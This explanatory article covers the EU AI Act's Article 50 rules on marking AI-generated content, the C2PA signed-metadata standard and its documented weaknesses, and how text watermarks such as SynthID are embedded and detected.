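Readers of content that no deployer has to label are protected only if they think to check it. Article 50(2), as the Commission reads it, does not oblige anyone to show them a verified symbol, so some expectations of the law look too high. Uuk reports that Ashley Casovan, of the IAPP's AI governance centre, expects people to go from making an educated guess about a picture to seeing such a symbol on it. Walter Pasquarelli, of the University of Cambridge, seems more realistic in saying that providers will have to work with platforms to make the marks visible.

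The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give the final interpretation, so a court could prefer paragraph 143.

The duty also doesn't require providers to keep a full provenance chain, which is a history of where content came from and what people did to it. This fits the Commission's view that marking concerns how content was made, not who made it, a limit that also reflects data protection law. The Code encourages companies to record the kind of edit an AI tool made, but doesn't require it. Without that record, a platform would struggle to tell a photograph with one retouched corner from one that was altered much more heavily, the distinction at issue in complaints from Meta's users.

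Article 50(2) does not cover source code or the comments that programmers write in it for one another. The Commission reasons that the provision exists to help people distinguish AI-generated content and avoid deception, so it does not cover material meant for computers to run. This reasoning makes sense for misinformation but is less convincing for a teacher marking a programming assignment, who may want to know whether AI produced it, much as a colleague marking an essay would.

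Other exemptions are based on proportionality. Technical output needs no mark if safeguards keep it within a limited group of professionals inside the companies concerned. A car's navigation system can use metadata alone if the product keeps its output from leaving the system. Live scenes in a video game may go unmarked where marking is not feasible, as long as players know that AI is generating them. These exemptions are fairly safe because each depends on the content staying out of general circulation, and they are no longer justified once someone can export the content.

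### What one provider built

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot, signed the Code in July 2026. It told users in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), published on 14 August, that future models would write watermarked text to comply with the AI Act. Anthropic is applying the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it by region, so a European rule now affects text that people read elsewhere.

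By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with watermark support, many released before August. In six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control word selection. Claude also attaches signed C2PA metadata to supported files, such as PNG and JPEG images. The Code generally calls for both a watermark and metadata on images, but Anthropic mentions no watermark in these images and does not explain how metadata alone meets that commitment.

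In other respects, Claude goes further than the law requires. The Commission treats AI translation as a minor alteration that needs no mark, and it excludes comments in source code. Claude's translations carry the watermark anyway, and its code comments can carry it too.

Anyone can check a file with Anthropic's free online tool, but the text detector is in private preview, open only to bodies such as regulators, media organisations, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some business customers. The Code permits restricted access for plain text because weak results could mislead people, but only until better detectors become standard. For now, ordinary readers who suspect that Claude wrote an article cannot use the detector to check, even if they are willing to verify it as described in paragraph 77.

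Recital 133 refers to detecting that an AI system, not a human, produced something. Even for those with access, Anthropic's watermark can show only that Claude was probably involved at some point. It cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. The United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* argues that Anthropic's policy is narrower than news coverage implied. The argument is fair, though Anthropic is open about most of these limits.

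### The position in December 2026

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Only providers of systems already on the market got extra time, until 2 December, and only for marking and detection. Nobody has to mark content made before 2 August, but a deployer that publishes an older AI-written text on a matter of public interest after that date must label it unless an exception applies.

A company that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two. The same concession covers somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies that break the marking rule (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Anyone can lodge a complaint. In Bovens's terms, providers face a forum that can question them about their marks and detectors and impose consequences, but the person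 who made the fake picture does not answer to it.

The Commission found the Code adequate on 8 July 2026, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, agreed the next day, according to the law firm Morais Leitão (2026). Companies had to sign by 22 July to be on the first list of signatories. The guidelines came out on 20 July, so companies had two days to compare their commitments with the Commission's final interpretation of the law.

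About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. The list kept by the European Commission (2026) had grown to 266 by 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, with 56 signing both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are among the providers. The deployers include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania, several Lithuanian and Greek news sites, and many small consultancies and advertising agencies.

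Amazon, Apple, IBM, xAI, Midjourney, Stability AI, ElevenLabs and TikTok are not on the list. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that Amazon and IBM had signed the EU's earlier code for general-purpose AI models, so their absence does not reflect a general policy against such codes. Adobe has not signed either, although its programs write metadata about AI use that photographers cannot switch off. A company that is not on the list may therefore still mark its output, but it has made none of the Code's specific promises, including free detection for fact-checkers.

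National authorities do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for AI systems built into the largest platforms and search engines, and for systems whose provider also supplies the underlying general-purpose model, which would seem to include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Poland's AI office began work on 28 October and was the first national enforcement body of its kind to be fully set up, according to 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology news desk. The Polish office can inspect companies, order them to correct faults, stop the use of a system and impose fines. Neither 凤凰网科技 nor Jarovsky reported any fine under Article 50 as the transition ended. The EU's common technical standards for marks were still in preparation, so the first inspectors will have to assess a company's watermark largely from tests the company designed.

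## Signed provenance metadata

IPTC considers C2PA the only technology that fits the EU Code's description of signed, time-stamped metadata, although the Code does not name it. C2PA refers both to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a non-profit standards body within the Linux Foundation, and to the specification it maintains. Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon take part in the coalition. The first version of the specification came out in December 2021 and the current one, 2.4, in April 2026.

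A C2PA record can hold much more information than a watermark, including the camera model, the editing steps and the part of the picture that an AI tool changed. It can also describe a photograph that no AI system touched, so people use the same standard to mark synthetic pictures and to vouch for real ones.

### How a tool signs a file

C2PA combines three older inventions. A hash is a short code computed from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different code. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. A certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a particular holder. Secure websites and signed PDF documents have long relied on the same kind of certificate (C2PA, 2025).

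C2PA (2026) sets out the signing procedure in its technical specification. The signing tool can be a camera, an editing program or an AI image generator.

1. The tool records assertions, which are statements about the file. They cover what happened to it, what kind of source it came from and which earlier files went into it.
2. It hashes the picture and stores the result as another assertion.
3. It lists the assertions, each with its own hash, in a document called the claim.
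4. It signs the claim with its secret key and supplies its certificate.
5. It can ask an outside time-stamping authority to confirm the time with a second signature.
6. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into a manifest, and embeds the manifest in the file or stores it elsewhere.

If someone later rewrites an assertion, it no longer matches its hash in the claim. If they also update the hash, the signature on the claim is no longer valid.

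Software called a validator finds the newest manifest and checks the signature, the assertions and the hash of the picture. It also checks whether the certificate traces back to an authority on the C2PA Trust List. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) distinguishes a "valid" result, where everything is intact but the signer may not be on the list, from a "trusted" one, where the signer is. A forger could still get a "valid" result by setting up their own certificate authority and using it to sign.

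### A photograph with a tree removed

Suppose a press photographer takes a picture of a minister with a C2PA camera. The photographer uses a generative tool to remove a background tree that seems to grow out of the minister's head, then exports the result for the newspaper. The exported file contains two manifests. The edit entries shown below follow an example in C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026).

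| Entry | Camera's manifest | Editing program's manifest |
|---|---|---|
| First action | "Created" | "Opened", with a reference to the camera's photograph as the parent |
| Next action | None | "Edited", with the time and the program's name and version |
| Source type | Captured by a device | Altered with generative AI |
| Area changed | None | A rectangle of 415 by 390 pixels where the tree stood |
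| Hash | Of the original photograph | Of the exported picture |
| Signature | Made with the camera's certificate | Made with the program's certificate |

The program writes and signs its manifest at export instead of signing each brush stroke. C2PA's implementation guidance recommends signing as seldom as possible, because signing takes computing work and sometimes a connection to online services. The entry for the changed area is optional, since some tools don't work in clearly bounded regions. When it is present, software can draw a box around the spot where the tree used to be, so the newspaper's editor can see where the image was changed, not just that AI was used.

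The editor can fully check only the second manifest, because the first contains the hash of the original photograph and the editor doesn't have that photograph. According to C2PA's explainer, the editing program instead checks the original when the photographer opens it and records the result in the new manifest. The editor therefore has to trust that the program checked properly.

The history can also have gaps. If the photographer had first cropped the picture in software that doesn't support C2PA, the history would not record the crop. C2PA holds that whoever signs the next version implicitly vouches for the crop as well, which is a demanding standard when the signing program never saw the uncropped picture.

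### A vocabulary for sources

The source types come from a fixed vocabulary maintained by IPTC, so that different programs can use the same terms. Three of them concern generative AI:

- `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` means that a model made the whole thing.
- `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia` means that someone used a generative model to extend, correct or enhance existing material.
- `compositeSynthetic` means that the work combines several elements, at least one of them from generative AI.

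A fourth, `humanEdits`, covers changes a person makes, for example to a picture that began as AI output.

C2PA's examples show how easily software could misread these terms. For the removed tree, the program enters the second value. In another example, a program enhances an existing file with AI and enters the first value, `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`, for that step, because the source type there describes the action and not the whole file. A platform that only searches for that value would tell its users that an enhanced photograph was entirely synthetic.

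The vocabulary also has no term for how much an edit matters, so removing a tree and replacing the minister's face would get the same value. A separate AI disclosure assertion can add detail, such as the model's name and the degree of human oversight, but only the type of model is mandatory. A tool can also store the prompt, the reference images and the random seed (the number that starts the generation process). This record would help anyone investigating how a fake was made. It could also expose the user, and C2PA advises tool makers to get the prompt writer's consent before including the prompt.

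A credential from an AI provider doesn't always mean that AI made the content. Anthropic notes that people also use Claude to convert files between formats, so a document written entirely by a person can carry the credential.

### Hard and soft binding

The hash ties a manifest to one exact version of the picture, which C2PA calls a hard binding. It exposes even tiny changes, but harmless ones, such as saving the picture as a smaller JPEG, also break the binding. Taking a screenshot or uploading the picture to a platform that strips metadata leaves no manifest to check.

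A soft binding is a watermark or fingerprint that can be used to recover a lost manifest. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* explains the watermark version. The signing tool hides an identifier in the picture and stores a copy of the manifest online. If the embedded manifest is later lost, a validator reads the identifier from the watermark and uses it to look up the stored copy. With a fingerprint, the validator can find the stored copy without anything hidden in the picture.

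The recovered manifest is less conclusive than an embedded one because its hash belongs to the original version and won't match the compressed copy in the editor's inbox. The editor has to judge by eye whether the two versions match, perhaps using a thumbnail in the manifest. C2PA acknowledges that people can remove or forge watermarks and that fingerprint matches are only probable. A forged watermark could link a fake picture to a genuine photograph's manifest. Soft bindings also work only while somebody keeps the stored manifests online.

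### What a valid signature proves

A trusted result shows that the signer made these statements and that the parts of the file covered by the hash have not changed since. C2PA acknowledges that the statements may still be false.

The signer in "this signer made these statements" is normally the certificate holder behind a product, such as a camera maker, not the photographer. According to C2PA's *FAQs*, the core standard does not attribute content to individuals or organisations, to protect privacy, though some groups are developing extensions that do. A manifest can also include "gathered" assertions, which the tool picked up from elsewhere and the signer doesn't vouch for.

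The best-documented case of a valid signature on a false picture involves a Nikon camera. In September 2025 Adam Horshack, who owned a Nikon Z6 III, found that its multiple exposure mode could combine signed and unsigned pictures into a single signed file. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes a later version. Horshack generated a picture of a pug flying an aeroplane with AI, encoded it in Nikon's file format and grafted the data onto a file, using a second Z6 III that had no C2PA function. He then used the multiple exposure method to get a valid signature. The signed picture was an exact digital copy of the AI picture, not a photograph of a screen.

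C2PA's *FAQs* describe faking credentials as infeasible because a forger would have to break current cryptographic standards. Horshack broke none of them, but tricked the camera into signing an image as its own photograph. Even a camera without this flaw would sign a sharp photograph of a computer screen, and the statement that a camera had captured it would be true.

Nikon suspended its signing service on 5 September, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reported. This stopped new users from installing certificates but did not affect those already in cameras. According to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*, Nikon then announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, which means declaring that nobody should trust them any longer.

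After Nikon revoked a camera's certificate in November 2025, validators did not reliably act on the revocation. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) later examined a signed AI image from the camera. Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature as valid, while another validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation, although both count as conforming products.

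The specification makes revocation checks optional to protect privacy. The only method it allows is asking an online service about the certificate, which can reveal to that service what someone is checking. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that downloading a complete list of revoked certificates would protect privacy better, but the specification forbids it. Nikon did face consequences of the kind Bovens requires, but an editor whose validator skipped revocation checks would not have learned of them.

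### Other weaknesses

Golaszewski and colleagues, including researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and the US National Security Agency, found further problems in versions 2.2 to 2.4.

The signed data doesn't refer to the outside timestamp, so an attacker can replace the timestamp without breaking the signature. The researchers did this to a test image, and validators displayed the altered date without a warning. A wrong date can matter to an editor as much as a false source type, because a newer timestamp would make a genuine photograph of an old flood look current.

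Tools may also leave parts of a file out of the hash so that users can remove private details later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro left out the location, and the researchers changed it in a photograph. A conforming validator displayed the false location without a warning. The researchers propose additional signatures for such details, so that users could still remove the details but any changes to them would be detected.

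Some signed files stop validating over time. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed it. Expired certificates are part of the reason. A trusted timestamp should prevent this by showing that the certificate was valid when the file was signed, but only if a tool added one. US law requires officials to keep some election records for 22 months, which is longer than this image remained valid.

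Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of the researchers' suggestions, but version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns. The researchers advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. The US Department of Defense's *Content Credentials* (2025) had been more encouraging, and urged organisations to start preparing while the standard matured. An organisation could reasonably follow both recommendations by signing its own pictures now, without treating a signature as sufficient reason to trust a picture from a stranger.

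Signatures on news photographs and court evidence may have to stay secure for decades. C2PA plans to support ML-DSA, a signature method designed to withstand quantum computers, once common software libraries support it. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) reports weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but it names no algorithms, and no public information connects the findings to C2PA.

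### Who checks the tools

C2PA launched a conformance programme on 4 June 2025 to assess signing tools, validators and certificate authorities. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed. More than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and C2PA warns buyers that there is a queue.

A tool that passes can get a certificate from an authority on the Trust List. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* explains that the certificate includes an assurance level, which reflects how well the product protects its signing process. An app that keeps its secret key in ordinary storage should rank below a camera that keeps it in a secure chip. This distinction is useful, but few newspaper readers will check the certificate to see it.

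The Trust List replaced an interim list, which C2PA froze on 1 January 2026. Files signed under the interim list still count as valid under the older rules, but validators don't have to apply those rules. Two correctly working validators can therefore return different results for the same photograph if it was signed under the interim list.

C2PA presents the programme as an independent sign that a product works correctly and securely, but Golaszewski and colleagues found that it relies largely on what companies report about themselves. By their account, nobody examines a product's source code or tests how it functions, and the programme sets no security requirements for validators. If they are right, the programme falls well short of the outside audits that Nemecek and colleagues wanted for watermarks. Two conforming validators also returned opposite results for the Nikon image, which supports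 the same conclusion.

Whether C2PA is an "international standard" depends on the meaning of the term. C2PA used it in July 2026, although Golaszewski and colleagues had written in April that C2PA was not one. Formal approval would come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where the specification is numbered ISO 22144. EBU (2025), the association of European public broadcasters, expected approval by 2025/26. ASIS&T's *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information* describes a draft on ISO's fast track, where a positive vote leads to publication. *Authenticity of information*, from the German standards body DIN, lists a draft dated January 2025. A companion standard for PDF files was at an earlier stage, with its committee vote closing in August 2025, according to ISS's *ISO/CD 32008*. These sources list drafts and votes but no published standard. C2PA seems to mean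 an open specification used in many countries, which is accurate, but regulators shouldn't mistake the phrase for ISO approval.

### Why missing metadata means little

C2PA gives different advice in two documents about files without credentials. The *Deployment Guidance* recommends treating them cautiously. In the explainer, C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust such files, and adds that nobody should judge a file's trustworthiness purely by whether it has credentials.

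A hypothetical example shows why the explainer is currently closer to the truth. Suppose a newspaper receives 1,000 pictures, of which 900 are genuine and 100 are fake. Only 2% of the genuine pictures and none of the fakes carry a trusted camera signature. That leaves 982 unsigned pictures, of which 100, or 10.2%, are fake. Since 10% of all the pictures were fake, the editor learns almost nothing from a missing signature.

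Now suppose that 90% of the genuine pictures carry a signature. Only 190 pictures arrive without one, and 100 of those (53%) are fake, so the editor would have good reason to be suspicious of them. A missing signature is informative only when most honest people sign their pictures and the signatures are still intact when the pictures reach the newspaper.

The absence of a mark of AI origin means even less, because the maker of a fake can remove the metadata by taking a screenshot.

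### Signing what is real

Some people conclude that it makes more sense to sign authentic material than to mark synthetic material. People who want to deceive may not cooperate with marking, while those who want their real photographs believed have every reason to keep a signature intact. A reliable signed date could also show that the reused flood photograph was years old, which no mark of AI origin would reveal.

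*ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義* (小寺, 2026), an article for the Japanese site ITmedia on a provenance summit in Tokyo, reports that people had hoped C2PA would expose fakes, but its role is shifting towards proving that real footage is real. The article's main example is Ukraine's public broadcaster, which faces AI disinformation in wartime. In Britain, Government Communications' *Content Credentials* announced a trial on government material in October 2026. The US Department of Defense already lets visitors to its media site click on a picture to see its provenance.

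Signed provenance metadata works best for publishers that readers already know. A signature from the British government lets a newspaper confirm that the government issued a statement, whether or not the newspaper believes the contents. A trusted signature from an unfamiliar phone app shows only that the app handled the file. Until signing becomes common, a missing signature is little evidence that a picture of the chancellor is fake, because most real ones are unsigned too.

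The burden falls mainly on people outside large organisations. The specification is free to use, but a developer who wants a "trusted" result must put the product through the conformance programme and pay a certificate authority, which sets its own fees. Photographers may need a newer camera. A witness who films an attack on an old phone cannot add the missing signature afterwards.

Other people can sign but have good reason not to. In an August 2026 article on the technology site Techdirt, Mike Masnick retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker records evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it anonymously to investigative reporters. She uses C2PA-enabled software because her distributors require it, and she entered her name, email address and country when she installed it. She hasn't used AI, but the provenance system could still reveal who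 she is.

C2PA can reply that its core standard doesn't require a name and that users can redact assertions. In the explainer's example, a human rights organisation removes details about the person who filmed police violence before passing the footage on. But the new manifest records that something is missing, and usually what kind of information it was. Tools are not allowed to redact the list of actions or the hard binding, because validators need both. The person who filmed the footage also has to know that it contains identifying information before she can ask anyone to remove it.

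The World Privacy Forum, an American research group, notes that C2PA's own study of possible harms acknowledges that people could lose control of personal information and that others could use the system to suppress speech. It also warns that missing metadata can count against a file. C2PA says it does not want a two-tier system in which people trust unsigned material less, but if signing authentic media succeeds, people will have reason to do so. In the example above, the share of fakes among unsigned pictures rose from 10% to 53% only because more honest photographers signed. A newspaper that wants to keep using anonymous footage will still need reporters who can check it by other means, such as calling witnesses and comparing the scene with maps.

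## Watermarks in text

Copying a paragraph from a chatbot into an email removes any signed metadata, so only a mark in the words themselves can survive. Text is hard to mark because readers can perceive every part of it, as Susser and colleagues point out, whereas software can slightly change a pixel's colour without anyone noticing. Older methods swapped synonyms in a finished text or inserted special Unicode characters. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, note that such edits can leave noticeable traces. Swapping a synonym also changes the meaning slightly.

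The methods that AI companies now use apply the watermark earlier, while the model is still writing. They work because a language model normally chooses many of its words at random.

### How a key supplies the randomness

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it draws one. In an example from Google, retold by the trade site Practical Ecommerce, a model continuing the phrase "my favorite tropical fruit is" might give mango a probability of 50%, lychee 30%, papaya 15% and durian 5%.

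To make the draw, the software can lay the fruits end to end on a line from 0 to 1. Mango covers the stretch from 0 to 0.5, lychee from 0.5 to 0.8, papaya from 0.8 to 0.95, and durian the rest. The software then picks a random number between 0 and 1 and writes the fruit whose stretch contains it, so 0.62 gives lychee. This procedure is called inverse transform sampling. *PURA* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the starting point for a watermark.

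A provider can compute the number, rather than draw it at random, by putting a secret key and the last few tokens (four, in Google's experiments) through a hash function. The result looks random to anyone without the key, but anyone who has the key and the text can recompute it at every position and check whether the words fit the numbers. Checking doesn't require the model, so it takes little compute.

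Anthropic compares text watermarking to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The game plays the same, but someone who knew pi and had a record of the moves could later work out where they came from.

A single word such as "lychee" can't prove that a text is watermarked, because people write it too. The evidence builds up over many words. Watermarking schemes differ in how they use the key and what the detector adds up.

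### Green and red tokens

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) introduced a scheme that much later work took as its starting point. At each position, a hash of the preceding text splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The software raises the scores of the green tokens before sampling the next token. If the model gives "overcast" (green) and "grey" (red) a probability of 50% each, doubling the weight of green tokens raises the probability of "overcast" to 67%. The lists change as the text continues, so the scheme doesn't permanently favour any word.

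The detector rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. Someone writing without the key will hit green tokens at a known rate, γ, simply by chance. The detector measures how far the actual count exceeds that:

z = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

Here *G* is the number of green tokens, *T* is the total number of tokens and γ is the expected share of green tokens. The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count typically varies by chance. Unmarked text should give a *z* near 0.

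Suppose γ is 0.5 and a text of 200 tokens contains 120 green ones. The surplus is 20, the standard deviation is about 7.1, and *z* is about 2.8. Roughly one unmarked text in 400 would score that high. If a text of 800 tokens has the same share of green ones (60%, or 480), the surplus quadruples to 80 but the standard deviation only doubles to about 14.1, so *z* doubles to about 5.7. About one unmarked text in 100 million would score that high.

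The same arithmetic helps to explain why the EU Code exempts text under 200 tokens. If tokens are independent and a watermark makes each one green 60% of the time, a detector set to flag at most 1% of unmarked texts will catch fewer than one in five marked texts of 50 tokens, about 70% of those with 200 tokens, and nearly all of those with 800. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) similarly reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages carrying the company's own watermark, at a 1% false-positive target. Providers therefore have to watermark texts just over the Code's threshold even though they may well fail to detect the watermark afterwards.

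A provider could detect shorter texts by favouring green tokens more strongly, but this would pull the writing further from what the model would otherwise have produced. The scheme is also sensitive to editing, because changing one word can scramble the lists for the words that follow it. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (2024) proposes using one fixed split of the vocabulary, and proves that this makes the watermark twice as robust to edits. But a fixed list favours the same words in every text, which gives an attacker a more consistent pattern to learn.

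### Aaronson's rule

In 2022 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, had already proposed a method that keeps the model's odds intact. The key and the recent tokens give every candidate token its own number *r* between 0 and 1. If *p* is the token's probability, the software writes the token with the largest *r*^(1/*p*). With some made-up values of *r*, the fruit example looks like this:

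| Fruit | *p* | *r* | *r*^(1/*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mango | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Lychee | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Papaya | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Durian | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.0008 |

The software writes "lychee". Papaya has a higher *r*, but the exponent penalizes unlikely tokens. Durian's 0.70 is raised to the 20th power, which gives about 0.0008.

Over all possible values of *r*, each fruit is chosen exactly as often as its probability requires. We can see why by treating −ln(*r*)/*p* as a waiting time, so that the token with the largest *r*^(1/*p*) has the shortest wait. Because *r* is uniformly random, the waits are like those for buses that arrive at random, with *p* as the rate of arrival. The chance that a given bus comes first is its share of the total rate, so mango is chosen half the time.

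The detector has no access to *p*, but it can recompute *r* for each token in the text. In unmarked text, *r* averages 0.5. In marked text, *r* averages 1/(1 + *p*) for a token that the model gave probability *p*, which is 0.67 for mango and 0.95 for durian. Surprising words therefore provide more evidence than predictable ones.

A drawback of this rule is that the same key and preceding tokens always produce the same next token, so a user who repeats a question word for word gets the same answer. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) also preserves the model's probabilities, but it takes the random numbers from a secret sequence that doesn't depend on the preceding tokens. Its detector searches for the best alignment between the text and the sequence, which helps when someone has added or deleted words.

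### A tournament between tokens

Dathathri, See and colleagues, who work at Google, developed SynthID-Text, the method that Gemini and Claude now use in some version. In place of one number per token, it uses several scoring functions, each of which gives every token a 0 or a 1. The key and the recent tokens determine the scores. Candidate tokens then compete in a knockout tournament. With two rounds, it could go like this:

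1. The software draws four tokens using the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed. It gets mango, lychee, papaya and mango again.
2. The scoring function for round one gives mango 1, lychee 0 and papaya 1. Mango beats lychee. Papaya and the other mango tie, and a coin toss sends papaya through.
3. The function for round two gives mango 0 and papaya 1. Papaya wins the final, and the software writes "papaya".

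Papaya scored 1 in both rounds. A word chosen without the key would score 1 only about half the time. The detector recomputes the scores of every token in the text and averages them:

Score = (1/*mT*) Σ*ₜ* Σ*ₗ* *gₗ*(*xₜ*, *sₜ*)

Here, *m* is the number of rounds, *T* is the number of tokens, and *gₗ* is the scoring function for round *l*. The token at position *t* is *xₜ*, and *sₜ* is the seed computed from the key and the preceding tokens. The average score should be about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text. Google also developed scoring methods that give some rounds more weight or learn from examples.

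Because each match has exactly two competitors, a round does not change a token's probability when averaged over all keys. If a token has probability *p*, both competitors are that token with probability *p*², and it is then certain to win. Exactly one competitor is that token with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and averaged over all keys it wins half of those matches. Its total probability of winning is therefore *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*), which equals *p*.

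With three competitors, the odds change. If two are mango and one is papaya, mango should win two thirds of the matches, but it wins only seven in twelve instead of eight. Google offers this version to people who need a stronger watermark and can accept some loss of quality.

Google used 30 rounds in most of its experiments. Running them one by one would take more than a billion draws for each token, so software has to calculate the outcome from the probabilities instead. Each extra round adds less evidence than the last, because every round uses up some of the randomness in the model's choice of token. Watermarking increased the time per token for Gemma 7B, a fairly small Google model, by only 0.57%, from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds.

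In Google's tests, watermarks made by the tournament were easier to detect than those made by Aaronson's rule in texts of the same length. The gap was wider when the model had less choice of words.

### Facts, code and proofreading

The amount of real choice a model has at a given point is called entropy, and no scheme can embed a watermark without it. Round one of the tournament shows why. If the two competitors are different tokens, the winner scores 1 three times out of four, because it does so whenever at least one of them scores 1. If both are the same token, the winner scores 1 only half the time, just as in unmarked text. Two draws from the fruit example differ 63.5% of the time, so the winner scores 1 about 66% of the time.

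Anthropic gives the example of a sentence that begins "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". The only right continuation is "Mathematica", so both competitors will almost always be "Mathematica", and the winner's score gives the detector almost no information. Green lists have the same problem. If all the wrong answers together have a probability of 0.1%, doubling their weight raises that probability to only 0.2%.

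Passages full of names and dates are low in entropy, meaning the model has few plausible choices for each token, so they carry a weaker watermark than fiction of the same length. Computer code is also usually low in entropy, since a different token can break the program. Code can still be watermarked in places where more than one name would work.

Proofreading gives a watermark even fewer places to act. Suppose Claude corrects six commas in a student's 1,000-word essay. The watermark can act in at most six places, however long the essay is, because the rest of the text is the student's own. This is good for a student who only wanted help with punctuation. Heavier editing gradually increases the evidence, but no particular score marks the point at which the essay stops being the student's.

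The EU Code bases its threshold on the number of tokens, but the evidence a watermark provides depends on how much choice the model had in picking them. The Code requires a mark in a list of the world's capital cities that runs to more than 200 tokens and exempts a 150-token poem, even though the list could hold a weaker watermark because its wording is largely fixed.

Better models may make the problem worse. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of their next token, and that training on human feedback can also reduce variety. Developers can narrow the choice further by lowering a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, the model always writes its most probable token, so there is no random choice for a key to determine.

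### What "no loss of quality" means

Researchers had used phrases such as "distortion-free" for several different properties. Dathathri and colleagues sorted them from weakest to strongest:

- **One token:** averaged over all seeds, each token appears with exactly the probability the model gave it.
- **One answer:** averaged over all keys, each complete answer is exactly as likely as it would be without the watermark.
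- **Many answers:** the same holds for a whole series of answers taken together.

A watermarking scheme can leave each token's probabilities unchanged on average and still make a whole answer worse. If the same four tokens occur twice in an answer, they produce the same seed and bias the choice of the next token in the same way both times. In bad cases, the model gets stuck repeating itself. Google addresses this by leaving a token unmarked if the four tokens before it have already served as a seed in that answer. This extends the guarantee of unchanged probabilities to a whole answer, but gives the detector slightly less evidence.

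Google's guarantee does not extend to many answers taken together. If 1,000 people put the fruit question to a model in the same words, about 500 would get mango without a watermark. Under Aaronson's rule, with the numbers in the table, all 1,000 would get lychee. A single tournament round in which mango and papaya score 1 would change the odds less, but it would still raise everyone's chance of mango from 50% to 67.5% and cut their chance of lychee from 30% to 10.5%.

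None of the 1,000 people would notice anything wrong, because each got a sensible fruit. Another key might have favoured lychee. Someone who compared the answers would find less variety than the model could have produced. Google's software can prevent this by storing seeds from earlier answers, but that makes the watermark harder to detect and takes more computing. The loss of variety hardly matters to a person who asks once, but it could matter more to a company that generates hundreds of similar product descriptions.

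The guarantees hold as long as nobody without the key can tell the hash function's output from true randomness. Susser and colleagues describe the marked text as provably indistinguishable from unmarked text to anyone who doesn't know what to look for. The guarantee is only relative to the same model without the watermark, so a model that writes badly will write just as badly with it.

Google also tested the method on real users by sending a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal share to an unmarked one, then comparing ratings across about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, both well within what chance would produce. But these ratings are a crude measure of quality, because each user saw only one version of an answer and few people would bother to click over slightly weak wording.

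In a smaller test, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers from Gemma 7B side by side, for 3,000 questions that called for an explanation of several sentences. They showed no significant preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. This is good evidence about explanatory prose, but weaker evidence about fiction or speeches, where word choice matters more.

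### The argument about word choice

John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, was not persuaded by this kind of evidence. In *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, Gruber (2026) argues that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so "He leaped at the chance" and "He jumped at the opportunity" are close but different sentences. He wants a model to choose the most precise word every time. He accepts compromises for speed and cost because they benefit users, but he objects to a watermark having even a tiny effect on the words because it serves somebody else.

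Gruber also objected to Anthropic's assurance that the watermark "doesn't change the meaning, quality, or readability" of Claude's responses. He had taken this literally and guessed that Anthropic would use invisible characters, since he couldn't see how a method that affected word choice would fit that description.

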